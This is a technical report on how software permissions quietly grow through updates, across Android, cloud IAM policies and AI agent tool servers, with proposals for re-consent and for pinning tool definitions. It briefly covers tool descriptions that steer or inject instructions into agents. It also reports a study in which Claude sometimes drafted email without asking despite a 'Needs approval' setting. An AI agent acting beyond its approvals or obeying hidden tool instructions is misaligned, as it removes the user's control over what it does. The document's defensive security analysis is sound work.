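Android still groups permissions, and reading the calendar and writing to it are in the same group. Suppose a user lets a travel app read the calendar, and an update adds the permission to write to it. When the app requests that permission, Android grants it without asking the user, because the user has already allowed another permission in the group. Until Android 8.0 in 2017, accepting one permission also granted every other permission in the group that the app had listed. Since then, the app has had to request each one, but the user still doesn't see the later requests.

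*Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,865,553 app releases and found that more than 17% of apps had at some point requested a new sensitive permission that Android would grant without the user's approval. The apps' code used over 56% of these permissions, and most app descriptions did not explain why. The researchers also inspected some apps by hand and found cases that leaked precise locations, contacts and call histories.

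The 17% is a share of apps over their lifetime, so it doesn't show how likely any one update is to add such a permission. It also depends on the user having accepted the first permission in the group, which people usually do. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks. The participants accepted 84% of the requests they saw, and 90% of those for the calendar.

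That acceptance rate is consistent with people thinking about their answers. One of their main reasons for granting or refusing a permission was whether they expected the app to need it, and they said they were comfortable with nine in ten of the permissions they granted. Run-time prompts help them judge a request because they can connect it with the feature they have just opened. If the system grants the second request automatically, the user makes no such judgement about it.

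Android also grants "normal" permissions, which it classifies as low-risk, without asking the user. Internet access is one of them. An address-book app that works offline can add Internet access in an update, which lets it send the user's contacts elsewhere without prompting the user. The effect is much like adding `cookies` to an extension that already has access to a site.

### Claiming a permission before it exists

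A phone's operating system upgrade can give an app new powers even if the app itself stays the same. In *Upgrading Your Android, Elevating My Malware*, Xing, Pan and colleagues (2014) describe "Pileup", a kind of flaw they found in how Android treated existing apps during an upgrade. A malicious app on the old version of Android prepares to gain privileges that exist only in the new version.

Android 4.0, for example, introduced a permission to add voicemails. An app on Android 2.3 could already list that permission in its manifest, but the older system didn't recognise the name, so the user didn't see the request when installing the app. When the user upgraded the phone to Android 4.0, the new system granted the permission without asking, so that the upgrade wouldn't break existing apps.

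Other, worse Pileup flaws let an app define a future system permission and set how strictly Android would protect it, or take the place of a system app that the upgrade was about to install. Xing and colleagues confirmed the flaws in every official version of Android at the time and in more than 3,000 versions customised by phone makers. They also built a scanner to find apps that had claimed future privileges. They showed that the attack was possible on a very large number of phones, but did not count victims.

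### Current rules on Android and iOS

Google has kept permission groups but stopped some sensitive permissions from being granted automatically. In 2018, Android 9 moved call logs out of the general phone group. Newer versions require separate approval for background location, and since Android 12 an app with only approximate location needs new approval from the user to get the precise location. Users can also grant access to the camera, microphone or location just once.

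Permissions can also expire. Android 11, released in 2020, introduced automatic removal of sensitive permissions from apps that the user has not opened for a few months. If the user reopens such an app, it must request them again. In December 2021, Google began extending this to phones running Android 6.0 to 10. On those phones it applies by default to apps built for Android 11 or later, and users can turn it on for older apps. They can also exempt an app that has to work unattended.

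This limits the damage if a developer sells an app that many people have installed and forgotten, because an update to it would not have access to the camera or contacts. It does nothing about an app in regular use. The Great Suspender would have kept its permissions under such a rule, because its users depended on it every day.

Apps on Apple's iOS ask for permission when they first need a protected resource, such as the microphone or contacts, and the developer has to supply a sentence explaining why. iOS never had Android's install-time list. An update can therefore install without a prompt, but the app still has to ask before it first uses the microphone. Apple has also split some permissions by what the app can do. Since iOS 17, released in 2023, an app can get permission to add calendar events without reading the calendar, and the user has to approve full access before an update can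 read it. Once the user has given full access, an update can use the same calendar data for another purpose without asking again.

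## How do cloud permissions grow when a provider adds new actions?

Browsers and phones sometimes ask the user before an update gains power, but cloud platforms usually don't. A company that rents computing and storage from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure may set a program's permissions once and never change them. The program can still gain permission to do things that were impossible when the company set them.

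### What a policy lists

A cloud platform's identity and access management (IAM) system controls what each account or program may do, based on policies that administrators write. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), a study of excess permissions in cloud applications, divides a policy statement into four parts: who it applies to, which actions it covers, which resources those actions may touch, and whether it allows or denies them. In AWS, for example, the action `s3:GetObject` reads a file from the S3 storage service. Google Cloud and Azure group permissions into roles, which administrators assign to people and programs.

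An agent that works through a cloud account is subject to the same policies. These policies determine the authorised set A in the model P = O ∩ E ∩ A, so when a policy widens, the agent may be able to do more.

A policy can come to allow more actions even if nobody at the company edits it. It may contain a pattern that also matches actions the provider adds later, or it may allow every action except those on a short list. The provider may also maintain the policy itself and add permissions to it.

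### A wildcard before and after a launch

A wildcard is a symbol, usually `*`, that stands for any text. In AWS's examples, `s3:*` matches every S3 action, and `iam:*AccessKey*` matches every IAM action with "AccessKey" in its name, including those that create and delete access keys.

Suppose a company has a program that reads stored sales reports and checks that they are encrypted. It needs two actions, `s3:GetObject` and `s3:GetEncryptionConfiguration`. The administrator finds nothing worrying among S3's other "Get" actions and allows `s3:Get*` to save time. A year later, AWS launches `s3:GetDeletedObject` (an invented example), which returns files deleted in the past 90 days. Because `s3:Get*` includes the new action, the program can now read documents the company thought it had destroyed.

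If C(t) is the set of actions that exist at time t, the program's permissions are:

permissions(t) = { a ∈ C(t) : the name of a matches the pattern }

The pattern stays the same, but C(t) grows with every launch. Comparing the text of this year's policy with last year's will show no change. The table shows how the launch affects four policies.

| What the policy allows | Before the launch | After the launch |
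|---|---|---|
| `s3:GetObject` and `s3:GetEncryptionConfiguration` | Those two actions | The same two actions |
| `s3:Get*` | Every S3 action that starts with "Get" | Also `s3:GetDeletedObject` |
| Everything in S3 except `s3:DeleteBucket` | Every S3 action but one | Also `s3:GetDeletedObject` |
| A list of read actions that AWS maintains | The actions AWS has listed | Also `s3:GetDeletedObject`, if AWS adds it |

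AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* explains `NotAction`, which names only the actions a rule leaves out, like a denylist in an agent's settings. The rule that allows everything except `s3:DeleteBucket` is one of its examples. Another allows every action in every AWS service except IAM, so it would cover any new service from launch. AWS tells customers to be careful when using `NotAction` to allow actions because it could grant more than they intended, though the warning doesn't mention future actions.

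The set of resources a policy covers can grow too. If a policy allows `s3:GetObject` on every resource, it will also cover files that the company stores next year, including those of unrelated projects. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found wildcards in the resource part of policies in 630 of the 789 applications they examined. In 354 of those applications, a wildcard covered every resource in the account.

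### Policies that the provider edits

AWS introduced managed policies in 2015, including some that it writes and maintains for its customers. In its announcement, AWS (2015) presented automatic growth as a benefit, promising updates "as AWS adds actions to services". According to AWS's *Managed policies and inline policies*, customers can't change the permissions in the policies AWS maintains. When AWS changes them, the update applies to every user and program that has the policy. One of these policies, `ReadOnlyAccess`, gains read permissions whenever AWS launches a new service.

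For some jobs, the customer wants permissions to grow this way. An auditor who has to see everything a company runs should also see new services, and would otherwise have to request access after every launch. But a company may also have given `ReadOnlyAccess` to a small reporting program because it seemed like a cautious choice. That program will be able to read data in services the company starts using later.

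AWS reasons that adding a permission to a policy doesn't disrupt anything but removing one could break a program that depends on it, so instead of removing a permission it may create a new policy. Existing customers therefore get additions automatically but may get a removal only if they switch policies. This keeps programs running, but it also means the policies tend to grow.

Google's equivalents are called predefined roles, and Google Cloud also updates them automatically when it adds features or services. In January 2026, according to a copy of an email posted on a blog, Google Cloud (2026) told customers that it planned to add permissions to the Admin, Editor and Viewer roles of multiple services on 29 March, so that each title would mean the same thing everywhere. Anyone who held an affected role would "automatically gain" the additions. Customers who objected could build their own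 role or write a policy denying the new permissions. Those who did nothing would accept the additions, even if they had never read the email.

Google Cloud (2026) later moved the date to 30 September, citing customer feedback and the need for time to audit the changes. Two months was apparently too short for some customers to work out how the update affected them.

Azure's built-in roles can gain permissions both when Microsoft edits them and when it adds actions that match wildcards already in them. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure RBAC documentation* lists 13 roles, including Reader and User Access Administrator, that contain `*/read`, which matches read actions across all services.

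Of the three companies, Microsoft warns most clearly about future actions, although its warning is for customers who write their own roles. Microsoft's *Azure custom roles* gives the example of exporting cost data, for which a customer can list five separate actions or write `Microsoft.CostManagement/exports/*`. The two are equivalent today, but the wildcard would also include any export permission Microsoft adds later. Microsoft recommends listing the actions because the extra access "may be unwanted". Its own sample role on the same page, for someone who monitors and restarts virtual machines, uses wildcards in seven of its eleven entries.

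| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintained by the provider | AWS managed policies | Predefined roles | Built-in roles |
| How they grow | AWS adds permissions for every customer | Google adds permissions for every customer | Microsoft adds permissions, and wildcards match new actions |
| What the provider tells customers | Updates reach everyone who has the policy | Roles update automatically | Wildcards in custom roles include future actions |
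| What a customer can use instead | A customer managed policy | A custom role or a deny policy | A custom role that lists each action |

### Custom policies and their upkeep

A customer who wants permissions to stay the same can write a policy that lists each action by name. Google Cloud's *IAM permissions change log* confirms that Google does not automatically add new permissions to custom roles. A Google Cloud article on custom roles explains that if Google adds a feature to its Cloud SQL database service, for example, the customer decides whether a custom role for database staff should include it.

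Customers who use custom roles have to decide whether to add new permissions to them. Google Cloud's *Deprecated IAM permissions* told customers with custom roles for the Gemini for Google Cloud interface to add several new permissions before 1 February 2026. If a company missed the notice, some Gemini features presumably stopped working for its staff. Google advises customers who base a custom role on a predefined one to check the predefined role regularly for changes. It also excludes some permissions from custom roles, and limits an organisation to 300 custom roles, plus 300 in each project.

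Custom policies can also grow without the provider editing them, because AWS and Azure both let customers use wildcards in them. AWS suggests starting a custom policy by copying one of its managed policies. The copy will not receive AWS's later edits, but any wildcard in it will still match new actions.

### The AWS support role in December 2021

AWS can also make a mistake when it edits a policy for all customers. In each account, AWS automatically creates a role that its support systems use to look up information about the customer's resources. Customers cannot detach, edit or delete the role or its policy, according to Check Point's *Leave It to The Machine*.

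At 23:48 Universal Time on 21 December 2021, AWS added `s3:GetObject`, the permission to read stored files, to `AWSSupportServiceRolePolicy`. AWS (2021) says that it did so inadvertently and that the permission remained in the policy for 8 hours and 35 minutes, until 08:23 the next morning. Yeboah-Duako and Datta say the company had meant to allow only viewing metadata, which is information about files rather than their contents. The faulty policy was version 20, according to Spectral's *Ensure 'AWSSupportServiceRolePolicy' policy does not use 'v20' policy version*. AWS reversed the change by making version 19 the default again for every customer.

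The AWS bulletin doesn't say who first noticed the mistake, but changes to AWS managed policies are public, and outside security teams noticed this one. JupiterOne's *Understanding Suspicious Updates to AWS Managed Policies* describes a team already on high alert over Log4j, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. JupiterOne calls the AWS update "dangerous and unable to defend against", since customers could see the new permission but could not remove it. The podcast Last Week in AWS's *Self-Disclosure Heals Many Wounds* presents the incident more favorably, as a blunder that AWS turned to its advantage.

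Spectral, which sells security software, says the new version gave the AWS support team access to all data in S3. AWS says nobody could have used the permission, because only a tightly controlled set of support systems can take on the role and those systems have no function for reading stored files. If so, in the model's terms, A grew but O did not, so the support systems' effective power P was unchanged. This defence is plausible, but it depends on how AWS's internal systems work, which customers can't inspect. AWS added safeguards to stop the policy from accidentally granting access to data again.

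The policy has kept growing since. AWS's log lists an update on 8 December 2025 that covers at least a dozen services, including S3.

Outsiders could spot the 2021 mistake because AWS had changed a published document. If AWS had instead launched a new action that matched a wildcard in customers' policies, those policies would have looked the same as before.

### How much access programs don't need

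Yeboah-Duako and Datta offer the best recent measurement of excess permissions. They collected open-source applications from GitHub in October 2025 and analysed 789 that run on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code on demand. Their software worked out from each application's code which AWS actions it used, and compared them with the actions its policy allowed.

In 376 applications (47.7%), the policy allowed more than the code needed. One task-management application had five functions that each needed one database permission, but all five shared a policy with six, so the function that only listed tasks could also delete them. Another application's functions had a total of 126 permission grants for an image-recognition service that its code never called.

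The 184 applications with a wildcard in their list of actions had an average of 2,878 permissions, compared with 15 for the rest. Most of the 184 used a wildcard for a whole service, such as `s3:*`, and ten allowed every action in AWS.

The study found that developers could remove 99.65% of all the permissions they had granted. The 184 applications with wildcards account for about 98% of the permissions counted, so this figure doesn't describe a typical application. The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

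The method probably overstates the excess somewhat, because the software misses actions a program calls through certain third-party libraries or by direct web requests. When the researchers tested reduced policies on a handful of applications, they attributed one failure to a permission the software had missed. The sample also consists of public projects built with one development tool, and companies may manage their private systems more or less carefully. The study looked at each policy only once, so it doesn't show how much of the excess was there from the beginning and how much came from actions AWS launched later.

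### Versions, change logs and reports of unused access

AWS keeps up to five versions of a customer managed policy, and the customer can restore an earlier one by making it the default. According to AWS's *Versioning IAM policies* (2025), only AWS can choose the default version of an AWS managed policy, so customers can't keep such a policy at the version they reviewed. Versions don't help with wildcards either, since last year's `s3:Get*` also matches actions added this year. An old version that was broader than the current one can also be a risk, because anyone with permission to change the default can restore it.

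Customers can learn what a provider has added from its published change logs. Google's log lists changes to individual permissions, and customers can subscribe to it. AWS publishes separate logs for its services. In one, it names the permission it added to a policy for SageMaker Unified Studio in August 2025. Microsoft's summary is less useful. In the entries for February and April 2026, Microsoft says only that it updated permissions for "several roles and resource providers" and links to long reference pages. To find out what a particular role gained, a customer would have to compare old and new copies of those pages.

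Administrators can also use reports of unused access to find permissions to remove. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer shows when someone last used a permission, and *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) strongly recommends checking this periodically and revoking unused permissions. The tool can also draft a narrower policy from a user's recent activity, although the paper warns that the draft may be too strict. For instance, a job that runs once a year may not appear in recent activity. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer Update* describes a later addition that guides administrators through revoking unused access.

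These reports work well for permissions that have built up over years. They are slower to deal with a new permission, because one added yesterday looks much like one that nobody has needed yet. The program can use the new permission until someone removes it.

### Upper limits on permissions

An upper limit works without waiting for a review. It is a separate rule that caps what a program may do, whatever its other policies allow:

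effective permissions = allowed by policies ∩ within the limit

In AWS, an administrator can limit permissions with a rule that combines `NotAction` with "deny", which blocks every action except those the rule names. If the rule for the sales-report program names only `s3:GetObject` and `s3:GetEncryptionConfiguration`, the program's `s3:Get*` policy will still match `s3:GetDeletedObject` after AWS launches that action, but AWS will refuse the program's requests to use it. Companies can apply such rules across many accounts at once with service control policies.

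A limit that lists forbidden actions is weaker than one that lists allowed actions, because it lets new actions through. Sonrai Security, which sells a product for managing cloud permissions, advises companies to update their policies for blocking unused services when AWS launches new ones. Google Cloud customers also can't write a deny rule for every permission. Sonrai's *Oct Recap* (2025) lists some sensitive permissions that became deniable only that month. Until then, a customer who wanted to keep such a permission from staff had to avoid giving them any role that included it.

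In Azure, a role's `NotActions` list subtracts actions from that role only. If an administrator excludes deletion from one role and then gives the same person a second role that includes it, the person can delete. Journey of the Geek's blog post *Azure Authorization* notes that people writing custom roles commonly mistake the list for an upper limit.

A strict limit needs the same upkeep as a custom policy, because useful new actions stay blocked until someone updates the limit to allow them. But one limit can cover hundreds of policies, including those the company's developers wrote in a hurry.

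### Proving that a new policy adds nothing

When a customer edits a policy, a small change in the text can make a large difference to what it allows. AWS therefore offers an automated check called `CheckNoNewAccess`, which compares the edited policy with a reference policy, usually the previous version. The comparison uses mathematical proof to cover every possible request, and the edited policy passes only if:

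requests allowed by the new policy ⊆ requests allowed by the reference policy

If the reference policy allows `s3:Get*`, a new policy that allows only `s3:GetObject` passes, even though its text is different. Changing `s3:GetObject` to `s3:Get*` fails, and so does adding `s3:PutObject`, which writes files. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* explains that the editing screen highlights the statement that grants new access and that AWS charges for each check. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that security teams automatically approve policies that meet their standards and look more closely at the rest. Reviewers could then skip the many edits that only tidy or narrow a policy. The same kind of comparison could apply to an agent's tools.

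If the reference policy allows `s3:*`, a program can gain every action in S3 and still pass the check. The check compares two policies, so it doesn't detect when AWS adds new actions. An unchanged policy that allows `s3:Get*` should still pass against its earlier copy after AWS launches `s3:GetDeletedObject`. The check also doesn't run when AWS edits a managed policy, because the customer hasn't submitted anything to compare.

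A companion check, `CheckAccessNotGranted`, is better suited to that problem. It fails any policy that allows actions the customer names. A company that reads about `s3:GetDeletedObject` in AWS's announcements could run the check on all its policies to find every one whose wildcard now includes the new action.

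## Which of these lessons hold for AI agents, and where do they fail?

Most of the lessons about approval from browsers, phones and cloud platforms also apply to agents, because they concern what a person agreed to, whatever the software. The mechanisms are harder to copy because agent tools have no common list of permissions. Chrome and Android can prompt users about an update because Google wrote a list that every extension or app has to use.

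### The systems compared

| | Chrome extensions | Android apps | Cloud permissions | Agent tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the permission vocabulary? | Google | Mostly Google | Each provider, for its own services | Each server names its tools, and each service names its scopes |
| Who enforces it? | The browser | The operating system | The provider | The client for tool calls, the service for scopes |
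| What triggers re-consent? | An update that adds a warning | First use of a sensitive permission, unless an earlier grant covers it | Usually nothing | It depends on the client; a missing scope can trigger a request |
| Do old versions stay available? | Companies can pin one | The store normally offers only the newest | Customers can restore their own policies but not the provider's | Local packages usually; remote servers only if the operator keeps them running |
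| Who reviews updates? | Google's store | Google's store | The provider | Sometimes the client's vendor or the customer, often nobody |

Re-consent is the weakest of these lessons for agents. Ameur and colleagues checked what eight MCP programs do when an approved tool starts accepting more kinds of input. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asks for approval again, and the documentation for the other two describes no such check. But ChatGPT's workspace snapshots hold back a changed tool until an administrator publishes it, so the gap comes from how companies build clients, not from the protocol.

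### Lessons that carry over

Approving something by name doesn't mean approving whatever the name later refers to. The Great Suspender kept its name under a new owner, and an agent's tools can also change while keeping their names. Ameur and colleagues found in Visual Studio Code's source code that it identifies a tool by its name, so a saved approval still applies after the tool's inputs change. Better proof of a server's identity would not fix this. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a draft extension to the protocol, would let clients verify cryptographically which server they are connecting to, but it acknowledges that a verified server can later turn a read-only tool into one that changes data while the identity guarantee still holds.

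Broad permissions hide new powers in both browser extensions and AI agents. Chrome shows no prompt for a new permission if the user has already agreed to a broader one, as Oliver Dunk of the Chrome team confirmed to a developer in Lobanov's *Extension new permissions* (2025). With agents, a broad permission can cause problems even without an update. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li and Tian (2026) describe a user who approves a file-reading tool for source code, after which the tool can read stored credentials without another prompt. They built a client add-on, ConLeash, that limits each approval to a range of arguments. Participants chose these narrower permissions 3.5 times as often as approvals for a whole tool. The study had only 16 participants, but it suggests that people choose broad approvals partly because clients don't offer narrower ones.

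Open-ended rules also cover capabilities added after the rules are written. This is true of both `s3:Get*` in a cloud policy and "always allow" for an agent's calendar server. The agent's rule is arguably riskier, because the new tool may come from a small company that the customer reviewed only once.

The last lesson is that a prompt works only if it is rare and people understand it. Agents already fail the first condition. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they mostly relied on frequent prompts or on a model that reviewed actions with little user control. Someone who has already clicked "allow" on thirty routine calls that day will probably treat a prompt about a new tool as another routine one. This is an inference, but it fits Android users' low attention to permission lists.

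A rare prompt can change what developers do. Maddock's extension lost 50,000 users after a prompt about a new permission, so Maddock withdrew the permission and made it optional. The prompt was still hard to understand because it mentioned the camera and microphone, although Maddock only needed to allow pop-up windows.

### No fixed permission vocabulary

The first claimed difference is that no operating system controls an agent's access to its tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as an untrusted user and its tools as system calls, the fixed set of requests through which ordinary programs reach files and hardware. In the four open-source agents the paper studied, add-ons could choose their own ways to reach files or the network, and a malicious add-on could replace a trusted tool. One of the agents, IronClaw, runs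 tools in a restricted environment, but only if it calls them directly rather than through an MCP server.

Credential scopes are named permissions that each service enforces. A calendar service can refuse a call outside the agent's scopes, whatever the tool's name or the model's reasoning, and this enforcement is as firm as Android's. But each service defines its own scopes, so a client can't apply one rule, such as "ask before anything becomes public", to all of them.

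The grant may also be broad from the start. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, a client should request every scope the server lists as supported if the server doesn't specify which ones the client needs. The list is supposed to be minimal, but the server's operator writes it. The Agentic AI Foundation also points out that OAuth, the standard behind these credentials, records consent once, and the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the person never pictured.

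Another approach is to define the missing vocabulary for permissions. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts Android's permissions into 18 capabilities for tool servers, such as reading files, running commands and reaching the network. Its software runs each server in a container that blocks anything not on the server's permission list. The developers who responded to the researchers' questions confirmed that the 18 capabilities covered everything their servers needed.

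So a common vocabulary is possible, at least for servers on the user's own machine, but it would not distinguish between the office calendar's tools. `search_events` and `share_calendar_publicly` both need only a network connection to the same calendar service, so AgentBound would treat them alike. A company would need a narrow scope to stop the sharing tool, as well as AgentBound to stop a calendar server that began reading local files.

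### New tools that work at once

In the cloud example, the sales-report program gains permission to read deleted files but never reads them unless someone rewrites its code or breaks into it. But an agent can call `share_calendar_publicly` minutes after the client loads the tool's definition. Periodic reports of unused access, which help in the cloud, may therefore come too late for agents.

The contrast with Chrome is smaller, because an extension update delivers a new permission together with the code that uses it, so the extension can also use it immediately. But a programmer wrote that code for some purpose, and a store reviewer can read it. With an agent, the model determines what the tool is used for in each conversation. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that permissions granted by users at installation assume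 somebody knows in advance what the program will need, whereas much of an agent's behaviour emerges as it runs.

Late review is more dangerous when agents can use new tools immediately. But the tools are no harder to block, because the client can withhold new definitions from the model.

### Descriptions that steer the model

Chrome can safely ignore a change to the wording of an extension's store page, because the wording can mislead a user but doesn't change how the extension runs. A tool's description does affect what an agent does, so the agent's client can't safely ignore changes to it.

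Requiring approval for every change to an existing tool's definition makes prompts more frequent. In their sample of package releases, Ameur and colleagues counted 2,004 cases in which a client would need fresh approval under this rule, or about 3.5 per update. In 807 of those cases, only the title or description had changed. A client that ignored changes in wording would prompt 1,197 times, but it would miss the rewritten description in Microsoft's scenario about unpaid invoices.

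Defenders of prompts may argue that a model could read the changes and list for the reviewer what the agent would gain. The AgentBound study offers some evidence. Bühler and colleagues had OpenAI models read the code and documentation of 296 popular servers and write a permission list for each. They sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers, and those who responded judged 80.9% correct as written.

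That is good enough for a first draft, but about one list in five needed correction. The test also used servers whose source code was public, and customers of a remote server often can't see its code. A model that reads a hostile description could also follow instructions hidden in it. It would be safer for ordinary code to find the changes and show them in full, with the model's summary alongside.

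### Tools that combine

Phones keep each app's data separate unless the apps or the user share it, but an agent brings results from all its servers into one context. Pirch and colleagues found trusted and untrusted data mixed this way in all four agents they tested. Model Context Protocol's March post on tool labels concludes that risk depends on the whole session, because users routinely connect several servers at once. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 12,230 tools, similarly concludes that tools that are harmless alone can be risky in combination.

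This difference is the hardest to address with the older methods. Chrome's update rule checks each extension separately. The same rule for agents would assess `preview_link` in isolation, approve it, and miss the leak it makes possible.

Still, a client has the full list of its connected tools, so it can check combinations that no server's operator could. The March post quotes a reader's suggestion to label tools that read private data, see untrusted content or can send data out. The client would then block any chain of actions that combined all three. This would work only if the labels were accurate, and the protocol's four current labels don't make these distinctions. They cover whether a tool only reads, destroys anything, is safe to repeat or interacts with external entities.

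*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) instead proposes checking each call when the agent makes it. Its "Cumulative Consent Ledger" tracks where data came from and shows the reviewer what the pending action would cause when combined with earlier ones. In the paper's tests, a monitor that used the ledger sharply reduced the unsafe effects of agents' actions. Such a check could catch a dangerous combination even if nobody had reviewed the update that created it.

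### Could an update prompt like Chrome's work?

*Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) describes a layer for Android that tells users at update time when an app has quietly gained permissions, and it needs no change to the operating system. An AI agent's client could similarly tell users when a tool server gains new powers. The client already receives the tool list, so it would not have to wait for a new protocol revision. The difficulty is deciding which changes should trigger a prompt.

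Model Context Protocol's own working groups have not settled how to treat changes made after approval. An agenda in the protocol's *Security Charter*, dated June 2026, lists three open questions: what a "list changed" notification means after approval, how to establish a tool's identity across servers, and whether declared capabilities are "hints or contracts". Nobody had volunteered to lead work on any of them. A later version of the charter still leaves open whether changes after approval are "versioning, re-approval, or security events". A separate Model Context Protocol group is reviewing six proposals to change the labels, according to its charter.

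#### What would count as "more"?

Even Chrome's fixed vocabulary can give odd results. In Idrees's *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update* (2025), a developer complains that Chrome disabled the extension after a small bug fix, although the update asked for nothing new. Dunk replied that the release had added access to `localhost:3000`, an address on the user's own computer commonly used for testing. Chrome had applied its rule correctly, but the prompt probably told users little about any real risk.

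For tools, the obvious rule resembles AWS's check on edited policies. The customer must approve a new version unless it accepts only calls that the approved version accepted. This rule would catch an `owner` parameter added to `search_events`, but it fails when the same call has a different effect in the new version. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's tool server. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both accept a call that creates a repository by specifying only its name, but 1.3 makes the repository public and 1.4 makes it private. The update is therefore safer, but if an operator rolls back to 1.3 after an outage, a call that the customer approved under 1.4 would publish the company's code. The researchers confirmed both effects with local recordings, without creating real repositories. A re-consent rule would have to cover rollbacks and changes to default values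 as well as additions.

A client would also need a baseline, a record of the tools the user has approved. Chrome's baseline lets a dropped permission return without a prompt. That seems unwise for tools, since a tool that returns after six months may have different code behind the same name. Chromium's handling of missing records is a better model. If Chrome can't determine on a new device whether the latest version of an extension added permissions, it disables the extension until the user approves it. A client that has lost its record of approved tools could likewise treat every tool as new.

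#### Who would judge?

The server's operator knows most about a change but has an interest in customers accepting it. A model could decide for the user, as already happens in some products. Michael and Roesner found that Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the user had chosen "Needs approval". All 16 participants in Li and Tian's study trusted ConLeash more than consent given by a model.

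Wu and colleagues trained a system to predict whether people would let an agent share particular data. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 66.9% of the time without a record of the person's earlier decisions. Decisions about a new kind of tool are probably more like the case without a record, and a mistake could give the agent a lasting power instead of sharing one piece of data.

*Anumati* (2026) proposes a formal rule with three triggers for renewed consent: the service publishes a new policy, the agent's model, tools or settings change, or the agent starts acting for a different person. The second trigger would detect `share_calendar_publicly`. But *Anumati* concerns an agent's consent to a service's rules, and each service chooses whether any change or only a new version requires renewed consent. To control an agent's growing powers, the company responsible for the agent would have to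 make that choice. Version numbers would be a poor trigger because Chen and colleagues saw tools change their behaviour while every recorded version stayed the same.

#### What if nobody is there to answer?

Chrome disables the whole extension until the user responds. Under the same rule, an agent that processes invoices overnight would stop, and its owner would soon look for a way to turn the prompts off. The March post notes that developers of autonomous agents already see confirmations as friction and prefer to restrict the environment the agent runs in.

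When a credential lacks a scope the call needs, the protocol gives little guidance to a client acting on its own behalf, which may request a wider credential or abandon the call. If the authorization server grants such requests automatically, the agent can gain access without anyone approving it.

A better default would be to let the agent continue with its unchanged tools, keep new ones off and notify someone who can approve them. Changed tools are harder to handle. The client could keep showing the model the old definition of `search_events` and refuse any call that uses the new `owner` parameter, so calendar search would keep working overnight. If the change made `owner` required, searches would fail until someone reviewed the change. This arrangement is an inference from how clients and servers work, and it can't preserve the old behaviour of a remote tool whose code has changed.

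## What does pinning hold still, and what does it miss?

Pinning means recording an approved version, definition or address and refusing anything that differs from it. A company can pin at five layers, each of which lets some changes through.

| Layer | What the company records | When the comparison happens | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Version number and a hash of the package file | At installation | New versions of unpinned dependencies |
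| Server host | The server's address | At each connection | New code at the same address |
| Tool definition | A hash of each approved definition | At each fetch of the tool list | Added tools and changed behaviour |
| Whole tool list | Every approved name with its hash | At each fetch of the tool list | Changed behaviour |
| Observed behaviour | Answers to a set of test calls | Whenever someone repeats the calls | Anything the calls don't reach or the answers don't show |

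### Packages and addresses

For a local server, a company can record the version number and a digest, which is a hash of the package file. The digest matters because someone who controls a private package store could put a different file under the same version number.

Neither record covers the other packages that a server depends on. While tracking 16 real servers for *ProbeID*, Chen and colleagues had to reinstall four of them, and three tools then gave different answers even though every server's version number was unchanged. The development kit behind those servers accepts a validation library from a range that spans two major versions, so the reinstall had presumably fetched a different version. Only the wording of error messages changed, but a malicious dependency can arrive in the same way, as it did at Postman. A complete lockfile covers these packages if it also records each one's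 digest.

A digest confirms that a file is the approved one, but neither a digest nor a signature shows that the file is safe. A security notice on Socket's *@ai-sdk/mcp* page reports that ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen all had valid provenance, a signed record of where a package came from. A company that accepted any release with valid provenance would have accepted all ten, but pinning an earlier version would have kept them out.

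A remote server gives the customer only an address, with no package to check. Vercel, a web hosting company, maintains the AI SDK, a kit of ready-made code for building AI applications. According to AI SDK's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the kit's client refuses redirects by default, so a server can't send it to another address. Developers can also list the authorization servers they trust, and the client checks that list before it contacts one. These protections stop some of the moves to an attacker's machine that Shen and colleagues count as rug pulls, but they don't help if the operator puts new code at the old address.

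### How to pin a tool definition

Clients can pin definitions on local and remote servers alike, because every server has to publish them. The method has five steps:

1. At approval, take each tool's name, description and input schema.
2. Write them in a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same text.
3. Hash that text and store the hash under the tool's name.
4. Repeat the first three steps on every later fetch of the tool list, but compare the new hashes with the stored ones instead of replacing them.
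5. Block any tool whose hash differs, and any tool that has no stored hash.

If B is the stored record, a tool t passes only if

name(t) ∈ B and SHA-256(standard form of t) = B[name(t)]

SHA-256 is a common hash function. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash.

The standard form is necessary because servers send definitions as JSON, a text format in which the order of fields has no meaning. A server might send the name first on Monday and the description first on Tuesday. Sorting the fields alphabetically removes the difference. For the office calendar's search tool, whose author has misspelled "calendar", the standard form might be:

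```
{"description":"Search the calender","inputSchema":{"properties":{"query":{"type":"string"}},"type":"object"},"name":"search_events"}
```

The table shows what happens to this tool's hash, and to the agent, after five different updates.

| Update | Hash of `search_events` | What the client does | Does the update add power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server sends the same fields in a different order | Same | Lets the tool through | No |
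| The operator corrects "calender" | Different | Blocks the tool | No |
| `search_events` gains an `owner` parameter | Different | Blocks the tool | Yes |
| The operator adds `share_calendar_publicly` | Same | Blocks the new tool only if it refuses unlisted tools | Yes |
| `search_events` starts copying every query to an analytics company | Same | Lets the tool through | Yes |

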